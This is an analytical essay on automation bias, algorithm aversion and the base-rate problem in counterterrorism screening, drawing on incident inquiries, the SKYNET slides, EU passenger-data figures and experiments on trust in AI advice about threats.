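The officer and the machine disagree in 38 cases, and the machine is right in 24 of those. If she cannot tell which 24 those are, her best policy is to follow the machine every time and accept 14 mistakes that she would not have made alone. An inquiry into one of those 14 would find that she had the right answer and abandoned it because the machine disagreed. That would look like automation bias, although no other policy open to her would have done better. If she followed the machine in a random 24 of the 38 disagreements, to match its record, she would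 get about 76 cases right overall, which is fewer than if she always followed it.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person takes the machine's answer when it differs from their own. Over-reliance is taking it more often than a rational decision-maker with the same information would, and under-reliance is taking it less often. Automation bias is a tendency towards over-reliance. For reliance to be calibrated, an officer must not only take the machine's answer at the right overall rate but also follow it when it is likely to be right and overrule it when it is likely to be wrong.

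Suppose the files contain enough evidence to settle all 38 disagreements. An officer who follows the machine in every one over-relies on it and scores 80. A colleague who follows it in exactly 24, but picks which 24 no better than chance, relies on it at the ideal rate and scores 76. Guo and colleagues would attribute the first officer's shortfall to her level of reliance and the second's to poor discrimination between good and bad advice. Now suppose the files contain nothing useful. The officer who always follows the machine is then doing as well as anyone could, so she is not over-relying on it. Whether someone shows automation bias therefore depends on the evidence available to her as well as on her decisions.

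The score of 94 also depends on the officer and the machine making their errors independently, and in practice they often don't. If both work from the same flawed records, they will tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, the machine is right whenever she is and also in ten cases where she is wrong. Both are then wrong in 20 cases, so even choosing perfectly between their answers yields only 80, which the machine would score without her review.

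### Measuring reliance

An agency's records rarely show how much its staff rely on a tool. If an officer approves an alert, she may have deferred to the machine or reached the same view on her own. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance from cases where the person's initial decision already matched the advice. Researchers usually address this problem by asking participants for their own answer before showing them the machine's. Twenty of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis did so.

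Researchers also measure over-reliance in different ways. Ten of the 22 studies counted any acceptance of wrong advice, ten looked at whether people abandoned a correct answer of their own, and two measured more broadly whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. In the example above, an officer who always followed the machine would over-rely in 20 cases by the first measure and 14 by the second, so comparing headline rates from different experiments can mislead. Twenty of the studies recruited novices, which makes it hard to know how trained staff would behave.

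### Refusing good advice

Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. It means rejecting a machine's output even though the machine is reliable enough to justify using it. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who dismisses an accurate AI diagnosis, which could lead to preventable deaths. The equivalent in counterterrorism is an analyst who ignores a good warning because it came from software.

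The evidence is mixed on which failure is more common. *Computer Says No* reports that people often prefer a human's recommendation and value it more highly. But in six experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the type of task and the level of automation indicate which tendency is likely to dominate. Experience with the tool also matters. *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which one invalid recommendation lowered people's trust more than one valid recommendation raised it.

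Iuzzolino and colleagues use "automation bias" for both over-reliance and under-reliance. This seems unhelpful, because the two failures need opposite corrections. A warning that makes a trusting officer more careful could make a sceptical one ignore a tool she should use. Whether someone relies on a tool too much or too little also depends on how reliable the tool is, not just on the person's attitude. In an exercise run by Hughes and colleagues, British officials demanded corroboration for an imaginary classifier's output. This was algorithm aversion only if the classifier was reliable enough to deserve more weight.

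### Other mistakes that look the same

An analyst who receives the alert about the travelling salesman and wrongly recommends surveillance may not have shown automation bias.

Complacency means that a person has stopped monitoring a system closely because she expects it to work. It concerns her attention, while automation bias concerns her decision, but the two overlap so much that researchers often treat them together. Omission errors usually result from both.

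Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on a single piece of information, usually the first one received. If the analyst reads "0.9" and then adjusts too little as she learns about the man's job, she has anchored on the number. She could have anchored on a colleague's tip in the same way. To show that the machine made a difference, an experimenter would have to label the same advice as a machine's or a colleague's and see whether people followed it more when it was labeled as the machine's.

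Confirmation bias starts from what a person already believes. If an analyst suspected the salesman before the alert and looked only for facts that fitted her suspicion, she was using the machine to support her own conclusion.

Selective adherence is a related problem, in which people accept advice when it fits a stereotype and resist it when it does not. An analyst might act on alerts about young Muslim men but investigate equally high scores for other people until she found an innocent explanation. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* describes three experiments on both biases. In the first, when other evidence contradicted a prediction about a teacher, participants were no more likely to follow the prediction if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert. In a later one, members of the public were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance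 when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference. This pattern did not appear in the final experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, which may have made officials more cautious. Selective adherence among officials is therefore possible but not established. An average rate of reliance could also hide it, because over-reliance on alerts about one group can cancel out under-reliance on alerts about another.

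The analyst may have preferred to act. In Skitka's car and reactor scenarios, one source indicated that action was needed and the other indicated that it was not. People tended to side with the source that indicated action, whether it was the computer or the gauges. In the reactor scenario, this tendency was stronger when doing nothing risked a release of radioactivity. Counterterrorism software nearly always recommends action when it produces an alert, and the feared result of doing nothing is a massacre. An officer who acts on a weak alert may be responding to that fear and not to the machine, in which case she would also act on a weak human tip.

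Finally, the rules may have left the analyst no choice. If a manual requires surveillance for every score above 0.9, an analyst who complies is following a procedure, though the manual's author may have trusted the software too much.

### The Patriot deaths and the USS Vincennes

Writers on automation bias often cite two military disasters, and the official inquiries support the label to very different degrees.

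On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, over Iraq.

Britain's board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that classification were broad. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. They followed a wrong alert, which is a commission error. But calling it automation bias requires showing that the crew had good reason to rely on the system less, and much of the evidence that could have corrected them was missing. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery was still waiting for the communications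 equipment that would have given it a fuller picture of the airspace.

The best reason to doubt a Patriot's classification was the number of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot units had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill someone eventually. But the board also described a largely automatic operating protocol and operators who had been trained to trust the software. The British inquiry also criticised the training for paying too little attention to false alarms. The charge of over-reliance is therefore better supported against the army that designed the procedures than against the crew who carried them out in a minute.

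The USS Vincennes's downing of Iran Air Flight 655 is a poor example of automation bias. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded an aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

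The Navy was investigating its own ship and expensive equipment, but a second American ship nearby also observed the aircraft climbing. Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part. The crew expected an attack, and one operator had reported a military identification code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at the airport. They then interpreted later information to fit that expectation, which is much closer to confirmation bias than to automation bias. If the crew had relied on the machine's altitude readings, one of the main signs of an attack would have disappeared.

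The equipment still contributed to the mistake. The ship's large display screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read changing numbers on a small one and work out the trend in the middle of a battle. Poor display can lead people to ignore correct data from a machine.

### What remains when the tool is gone

A separate claim is that relying on machines erodes people's own judgement, so that they do worse even without the machine. Krebs suggests something similar in warning that predictive tools numb judgement. To test this claim, researchers would have to take the tool away and measure how well people judge without it.

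In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked participants to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in an image. A fictitious AI classified 50 of the 60 images correctly, but it was always wrong about one type, in which the colours were split 40 to 60. In the second experiment, which had 199 participants, those with the AI misclassified 35 per cent of these images, compared with 6 per cent for those without it. The participants with the AI made errors more often as they gained experience with it.

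After the researchers removed the AI, its former users still misclassified 18 per cent of the key images, compared with 5 per cent in the group that had never had it. They also tended to extend the AI's error to new images in which the colours were equally common. In a third experiment, the error rate among people who had lost the AI was 33 per cent, not significantly lower than when they had it. Starting without the AI gave no protection either, as people who did so got 7 per cent of the key images wrong at first, but 37 per cent once the AI began to advise them. About 81 per cent of participants in that experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes.

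These people still classified the other clear-cut images almost perfectly, so they had kept their general skill and seem to have learned one specific error from the machine. Vicente and Matute also suggest that they may have needed time to start looking carefully again. The unaided test followed immediately, so the experiments do not show how long the effect lasts. Something similar could happen to analysts whose software keeps flagging a harmless travel pattern as suspicious. If those analysts then labeled cases for the next version of the software, they would pass the error back to it.

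Evidence of lost skill among experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations carried out without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of cases before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

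A tool can also prevent people from learning a skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey, published in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17 per cent lower in an exam taken without it than students who had practised alone. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

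The colonoscopy result probably applies best to visual searches, such as scanning drone footage or comparing faces. It applies less to judging whether a suspect intends to attack, which draws on many kinds of evidence and which people do poorly to begin with. A hospital can notice that its detection rate has dropped because a laboratory can confirm what a growth was. A security service seldom gets such confirmation, so its analysts could get worse for years without the service being able to measure the decline. The risk may be greatest for recruits who have only ever worked with the software, since they have no earlier unaided performance to compare with.

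## Why most alerts are false when terrorists are rare

A screening tool can classify 99 per cent of people correctly and still be wrong in nearly every alert it raises, because terrorists are so rare among the people it screens. A short formula shows how large this effect is.

Statisticians call the share of alerts that are correct the positive predictive value. It depends on the detection rate s (the share of terrorists whom the tool flags), the false-positive rate f (the share of everybody else whom it flags) and the base rate p:

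positive predictive value = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Correctly flagged terrorists make up a share sp of the whole population, and wrongly flagged innocent people make up a share f(1 − p). When p is tiny, the second share can be much larger than the first even if f is small.

### Ten million travellers

Suppose that 10 million travellers include 100 terrorists, a base rate of one in 100,000. A tool detects 90 per cent of terrorists and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else. It therefore flags 90 terrorists, but it also flags 1 per cent of the other 9,999,900 travellers, which is 99,999 people. The positive predictive value is

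90 / (90 + 99,999) = 0.0009

or about 0.09 per cent. An officer working through the alerts would come across a terrorist about once in every 1,100.

A supplier could truthfully tell the agency that the tool flags only 1 per cent of innocent travellers. An official might take this to mean that only 1 per cent of flagged travellers are innocent, when the real figure is 99.91 per cent.

An alert is still informative, because it multiplies the odds that a traveller is a terrorist by s/f, here 90, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,100. That may justify checking his file, but hardly detaining him. A better detection rate would change little, because even if the tool flagged all 100 terrorists, only 0.1 per cent of its alerts would be correct. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009 per cent, or 90 innocent people in 10 million.

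### What review adds and how deference removes it

Human review works as a second test. Suppose the reviewer has the same error rates as the tool, so she confirms 90 per cent of the flagged terrorists and 1 per cent of the flagged innocent travellers. Suppose also that her errors are independent of the tool's. Now suppose a second reviewer accepts half of all alerts without reading them and judges the rest as well as the first reviewer does.

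| | Terrorists still flagged | Innocent travellers still flagged | Share of alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 90 | 99,999 | 0.09% |
| Tool, then proper review | 81 | about 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Tool, then a reviewer who accepts half unread | 85.5 | about 50,500 | 0.17% |

Proper review leaves 1,081 cases, few enough for a security service to investigate more closely, but they still include 12 innocent people for every terrorist. The second reviewer leaves more than 50,000 cases. Although she does half of her job properly, her automation bias removes nearly all the benefit of review.

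Proper review passes so few false alerts that even a little deference to the system can double their number. A reviewer who accepted just one alert in a hundred without reading it would wrongly confirm alerts about roughly 2,000 innocent travellers instead of 1,000, and the share of confirmed alerts that were correct would fall from 7.5 to 3.9 per cent.

The deferential reviewer also misses fewer terrorists than the careful one, because she clears fewer people. An agency that tracked only the attackers it missed would judge her the better reviewer.

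Even a reviewer who does not defer to the software can leave innocent travellers flagged if she has only the data that produced the false alerts. If that data let her clear only half of these travellers, 50,000 would remain flagged, however carefully she read each file.

We can't tell from this arithmetic whether reviewers will defer to the alerts. In Skitka's flight simulator, the aid's instructions were nearly always right, so students had some reason to be less vigilant. Here nearly every alert is wrong, and an officer who dismissed all of them would be right 99.91 per cent of the time. If she learned how each case turned out, she might well start ignoring the tool. Counterterrorism officers seldom learn this, so they may go on trusting the alerts.

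### SKYNET's seven couriers

The NSA's phone-metadata program had a far lower false-positive rate than the imaginary tool. According to the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a leaked slide presentation, analysts first scored phones by how similar they were to an average known courier's. To catch half of the known couriers, this method had to flag at least 20 per cent of ordinary phones. The analysts then tried a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, and the false-positive rate fell to 0.18 per cent. Extra training data reduced it to 0.008 per cent.

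Across the 55 million Pakistani phones that the program scanned, a false-positive rate of 0.18 per cent produces 99,000 false alerts and a rate of 0.008 per cent produces 4,400. Nobody knows how many couriers there were. If there were 100 and the program found half of them, about 1.1 per cent of its alerts would be correct at the lower rate. With 1,000 couriers, about 10 per cent would be correct. Half of the alerts would be correct only if there were about 8,800 couriers.

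Even these figures are based on little evidence. The analysts measured false alarms on 100,000 randomly chosen phones, so the rate of 0.008 per cent means about eight phones. They measured detection on only seven known courier phones, so one more hit or miss changes the detection rate by 14 percentage points.

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic". According to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, he thought a flaw in how the NSA trained the algorithm made the results unsound. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* reported that he called random forests a good algorithm and did not object to them in themselves.

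The analysts scored each of the seven known couriers with a model trained on the other six, which is a standard precaution. But all seven served al-Qaeda's senior leadership. If they shared working habits, the test shows that the program could find another member of the same circle, but shows little about whether it could find couriers elsewhere.

The extra training data raise a further doubt because the analysts picked them partly for the trait that the model was supposed to discover. They searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the phone numbers with "interesting" travel patterns, but travel was also one of the things the model scored.

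The analysts also checked how many high-scoring phones the NSA had already "tasked", meaning selected for surveillance. They found 21 in the top 500, compared with fewer than one expected by chance, and concluded that they were on the right track. The scores were clearly not random. But the NSA may have been watching some of the 21 for reasons unrelated to carrying messages, and the check provides no information about the other 479.

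One slide names Ahmad Zaidan, whom International Business Times' *Skynet* identifies as Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The phone that analysts thought was probably his had the highest score among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The slide says he works for Al Jazeera but also lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, with no evidence for either membership. A reporter covering armed groups may travel between the same cities as a courier, so his job could explain the score. The analysts nonetheless included the score among their findings instead of presenting it as a warning about the method.

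Some critics also linked the scores to drone strikes. Gorilla Radio Blog's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016), a repost of an Ars Technica article, makes the charge in its title but concedes that the slides leave open whether the scores aided human judgement or replaced it. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* answered that the public does not know what the NSA did with the data, and that the government did not seem to treat every match as a threat. The dates also weaken the charge, because American drones had been killing people in Pakistan since 2004 and the analysts still called their results preliminary in June 2012. No public evidence shows that a score led directly to a strike, but nobody outside the government can rule it out because so much is still secret.

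### What happened to Europe's passenger alerts

Airlines send booking data to national units in Europe, which compare it with police databases and, separately, check it for patterns such as odd routes or payment methods. According to the European Commission (2020), automated checks flagged 0.59 per cent of passengers in 2019, and after review officials passed on 0.11 per cent of all passengers to the competent authorities. The figures for 2018 were 0.25 and 0.04 per cent, so reviewers rejected more than four in five flagged passengers in both years. The digital rights network EDRi argues in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* that such an error rate should be ample evidence that the automated analysis is unsuitable.

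The small percentages do not prove that the system is well targeted, although the Commission concluded that they do. The imaginary tool flagged only 1 per cent of travellers, yet 99.9 per cent of its alerts were false. The Commission also wrote that human verification "ensures the elimination" of false matches, which assumes that reviewers neither defer to the system nor make mistakes.

A passenger whose match survives review is also not necessarily a terrorist. Often the reviewer has confirmed only that the passenger is the person listed in the database, who may be wanted for something else. The most recent German figures come from two answers by the federal government (Bundesregierung) to members of parliament, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). The passenger totals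 count frequent flyers more than once.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from database matches | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from pattern matches | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases that survived review | 89,982 (42%) | 100,406 (41%) |
| Wanted people found and identified | 10,426 | 12,819 |
| Of these, people wanted for arrest | 1,525 | 1,556 |

Far fewer alerts used to pass review. Reviewers reduced 111,588 matches to 1,960 in 2019 and 78,179 to 5,347 in 2020, according to *Passenger data at German police* (2021). Many false matches came from similar names, and bookings often lacked a date of birth. The later increase does not prove that the software improved, because the government now counts cases, which can each include several matches, and many cases do not concern wanted people. In 2025, 76,204 referrals were about wanted objects, and the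 government has no figures on their outcomes.

German reviewers had a manageable task. The passenger unit has 100 posts, so even if every employee reviewed alerts, each would handle about eleven cases per working day. Reviewers could settle many cases by checking a date of birth or passport number. No such record exists for what a passenger intends to do, so their success at sorting out mistaken identities is weak evidence that review would work as well on predictions.

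The pattern matches come closest to prediction, and they made up under 2 per cent of cases in 2025. The government does not report how many of them were upheld on review, the figure most needed to judge them. It also does not separate terrorism from other crime. Of the 83 patterns in use in October 2025, 53 belonged to the federal police, 27 to customs and only three to the Federal Criminal Police.

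In its 2022 ruling on passenger data (case C-817/19), the Court of Justice of the EU considered staff checks of automated matches essential and set conditions for them. Member states must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for deciding whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The patterns used to flag passengers must take account of exonerating as well as incriminating evidence. These conditions give reviewers a standard to test each alert against, which makes it harder to approve one without scrutiny.

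According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, the court excluded self-learning systems because the judges feared that nobody might be able to establish why such a program had produced a match, which would deprive passengers of an effective remedy in court. A reviewer would face the same obstacle before any case reached a judge, because she could not see the program's reasoning to check it.

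### The case against predictive data mining

The American debate over these numbers began much earlier. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper (2006) argued that agencies should not use statistical patterns to look for unknown terrorists at all. Jeff Jonas was a scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

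They argued first that terrorism offers too few examples to train a predictive model. Banks train fraud models on many thousands of known cases a year, while major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years and differ in planning and execution. Flagging unusual behavior instead would catch many innocent people, because most people are unusual in some respect, and could miss terrorists who take care to act normally.

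Their second argument was about base rates. They imagined a medical test for a disease that one person in a thousand has. The test detects 99 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy people. Used on 300 million Americans, it would detect 297,000 cases and lead to biopsies for nearly three million healthy people. A terrorism search with a similar error rate would also produce so many false leads that investigators would have less time for real ones.

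Jonas and Harper's real-world example is a list that Hank Asher, a data broker, compiled just after the September 11 attacks. He searched his company's records for people with characteristics that he associated with terrorists, including ethnicity and religion, and found 1,200 names, five of them hijackers. Jonas and Harper point out that more than 99 per cent of the list was wrong even though Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks and how.

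Asher's list of 1,200 people included five of the 19 hijackers and missed the other 14. Five in 1,200 is a concentration about 66,000 times higher than 19 in 300 million. But Asher had chosen his criteria with the hijackers in mind, so this result doesn't show how well the criteria would predict the next attack.

Jonas and Harper wanted investigators to start from known suspects. Before the September 11 attacks, US officials knew that two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had links to al-Qaeda. Al-Hazmi was in the San Diego phone book. The FBI assigned one agent to find al-Mihdhar and treated the search as routine. Other hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers and a frequent-flyer number, so finding these two could have led to the rest.

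The formula shows that this approach is much more efficient because it raises the base rate. Suppose investigators pull the records of 200 people who share an address, a bank card or a phone number with a suspect, and ten of them belong to the plot. The tool from the traveller example would flag nine of the ten and about two of the other 190, so more than 80 per cent of its alerts would be correct. Its error rates are the same as before, but the base rate is now one in 20 instead of one in 100,000. However, the search misses any attacker who has no traceable link to a suspect.

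### Narrower searches and cheaper checks

Kim Taipale, who directed a research centre on technology and security policy, replied to Jonas and Harper a month later in testimony to a US Senate committee, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007). He accepted the arithmetic. In his own example, a 99.9 per cent accurate tool searching for 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people would wrongly flag about 300,000. But he objected to the assumption that an agency would run one tool over the whole population and treat every match as a suspect.

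Taipale suggested starting with a group in which terrorists are more common. If the agency in the traveller example could identify 100,000 travellers who included 50 of the 100 terrorists, the tool would produce 45 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so 4.3 per cent of its alerts would be correct before any review. But the other 50 terrorists would not be screened. To find them, he proposed following the connections of each terrorist the agency did find, which helps much more with organised groups than with people acting alone. The choice of group can also introduce prejudice, as Asher's criteria did.

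Taipale also proposed several rounds of checks. An easy first check would discard most people, and only the rest would face a more accurate and intrusive one. For example, an agency might look for frequent-flyer accounts that several people share, then check whether any of these users has a link to a known suspect. He cited research on model systems in which such designs greatly reduced false positives and missed almost no targets, but he acknowledged that real systems needed more study. The gain depends on the later checks using different information and on people carrying them out properly, which automation bias makes less likely.

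To deal with the shortage of examples, Taipale proposed looking for activities that precede an attack, such as identity theft, buying weapons or attending a training camp. These are more common than attacks, so a model has more to learn from. But most people who steal identities or send money abroad have no connection with terrorism, so a program that accurately detects one such activity would still be poor at detecting terrorists. Taipale therefore wanted to combine several models, each designed to detect a different activity.

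The two sides disagreed less than their language suggests. Taipale quotes an earlier remark by Jonas that data mining could help an agency decide whom to look at first when it already had too many people of interest, such as the hundreds of thousands in the United States with expired visas. Taipale wanted agencies to use matches only as grounds for further inquiry, and he warned that the more people rely on systems based on probability, the more likely they are to believe something false. An alert that is right once in 1,100 times may be a reasonable way to sort files if the people who receive it remember how rarely it is right.

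Public evidence could not settle the dispute. When the same committee asked whether data mining had prevented attacks, Harper (2007) replied in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* that secrecy made it hard to establish which programs used data mining, let alone whether it worked.

### Forecasting places

An agency can also raise the base rate by predicting where an attack will happen instead of who will commit it. Taipale mentioned this use in passing, as a way to decide which places need more protection. Raven Sentry, a system that American forces used in Afghanistan, forecast which places were at risk of insurgent attack.

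Suppose a country at war has 400 districts and insurgents attack 20 of them in a given week. A tool that detects 70 per cent of the threatened districts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others would produce 14 correct alerts and 19 false ones, so 42 per cent of its alerts would be correct. This tool has a lower detection rate and a higher false-positive rate than the tool for travellers, yet its alerts are hundreds of times more likely to be right. Frequent attacks also give developers more examples to learn from, and commanders find out within a week whether a forecast came true.

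Most of this advantage disappears in a country at peace. If a district suffers an attack once in several decades, a forecast for any particular week has the same problem as a search for terrorists among travellers. The harm from a false alert depends on the response. Extra guards outside a government building inconvenience few people, but if soldiers search every house in the district, a single false alert can affect thousands.

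## Experiments on trust in machine advice about threats

When most alerts are false, human review helps only if reviewers are willing to overrule the machine. Researchers have tested this by giving people machine advice about enemies, terrorists and targets, with seemingly contradictory results. In one set of experiments, volunteers abandoned correct answers because a robot gave different ones. In another, Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike based on information from a machine than from a human officer.

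### Advice that nobody could check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to imagine that they were directing a drone. Participants saw eight images of possible destinations for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had shown. After a robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

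The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs, but not that its opinions were random. It disagreed with them half the time, whether they were right or wrong.

In the first experiment, 135 participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed and kept it in 98.8 per cent of the cases where the robot agreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but after the robot disagreed their accuracy was 53.8 per cent, little better than chance. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen.

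These figures also show how selectively people gave way. Let a be the share of correct answers that they reversed, and b the share of wrong ones. Because the robot disagreed at random, about 72.1 per cent of the answers it disputed should have been correct, so

0.721a + 0.279b = 0.583

0.721(1 − a) + 0.279b = 0.538

The solution is a ≈ 0.53 and b ≈ 0.72. People gave up about half of their correct answers and nearly three-quarters of their wrong ones, so they had some sense of when they had made a mistake. But because they started with far more correct answers than wrong ones, the robot's advice did more harm than good.

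For the second experiment, Holbrook and colleagues recruited 423 people online and compared three robots. The simplest gave its verdict in a text box and never reacted to the participant, yet people reversed 65.1 per cent of the answers it disputed. Across all three robots the rate was 67.3 per cent, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is puzzling. If people had reversed correct and wrong answers equally often, their accuracy would have been about 45 per cent, and Holbrook and colleagues report that they reversed correct ones less often, which should have kept accuracy above that.

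People mostly deferred to the robot when they were unsure. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it. Those who changed their answer were no surer afterward, with an average confidence of 48. In a case file, an analyst's revised verdict would look as firm as any other, even if the analyst was only half convinced of it.

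Nobody told the participants whether their answers were right, so they could not learn how reliable the robot was. Their only clue, a weak one, was how often the robot disagreed with them. Two independent observers who both do better than chance should agree more than half of the time, so disagreement in six trials out of 12 suggested that the participant, the robot or both were guessing, without showing which. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Changing a doubtful answer was reasonable for anyone who believed the robot was better, but they had no good reason to believe it, because nothing in the experiment showed that the robot was any good.

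Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser, so people might have deferred to a confident stranger just as often. They also stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying targets. As in counterterrorism, though, participants had to decide without finding out whether they or the machine was right.

Klichowski (2020), in *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,500 online participants a question they had no way to answer. They imagined a police officer in a room with six people, one of whom was a terrorist who would kill everyone within a minute. An invented app scanned the six faces and reported how many Facebook friends each person had and how often they posted. Four of the six stood out in one respect, while the other two, C and F, were average in both.

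Half of the participants received no advice, and almost none of them chose C or F. Their most common choice, at 34 per cent, was E, who posted often. The other half learned that an AI had named C, and 35 per cent of them chose C. All of those who did said they had trusted the AI, and one wrote, "Because artificial intelligence does not lie." In a laboratory version, 55 students watched a humanoid robot with a police badge and a replica pistol pick out C, and more than 85 per cent agreed with it.

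Klichowski regards C as a clearly wrong answer, but Facebook activity reveals nothing about terrorism, so E was no better. Several features of the design also limit what it can show:

- It had no human adviser for comparison, as Klichowski acknowledges.
- The laboratory version had no group without advice.
- Women made up about four-fifths of the online sample and all but three of the laboratory one.

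When the researchers told the laboratory participants that the robot's choice made no sense, the participants replied that it must have known something humans could not. That would have been a good reason to follow the robot if it had been true. An analyst who receives an alert from a secret system may reason the same way, and she cannot easily find out whether the system has better information or is picking people much as the robot did. The experiment shows that a machine can make someone a suspect merely by naming him, even if hardly anyone would have chosen him unaided.

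### Advice that people could check

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback on their answers, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were obscured and they had only seven or ten seconds for each.

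After most answers, participants received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. But they had randomised whether the advice was correct, so even an "extensively tested" adviser was no more reliable than chance.

People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. This rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. In the raw data, the peak came near the average respondent's background score, only about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand. They suggest that beginners distrust the machine, people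 with slight knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to question it.

This explanation is plausible, but the curve does not show it directly, because the curve includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The people at 16 per cent might have been better at spotting bad advice, or they might have ignored good advice as well. Another result supports the first reading. Among people who had done badly in practice, the proportion of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. However, only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so there is little data at the upper end of the scale.

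Participants changed their answers most often for the human analyst when advisers were described as extensively tested, but more often for the AI when advisers were described as still in testing. Those who got all five practice rounds right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five rounds right, when guessing would have produced 2.5, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer to someone else's.

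### Cadets against the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

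Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for age, sex, practice results, attitudes to AI and background in AI, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

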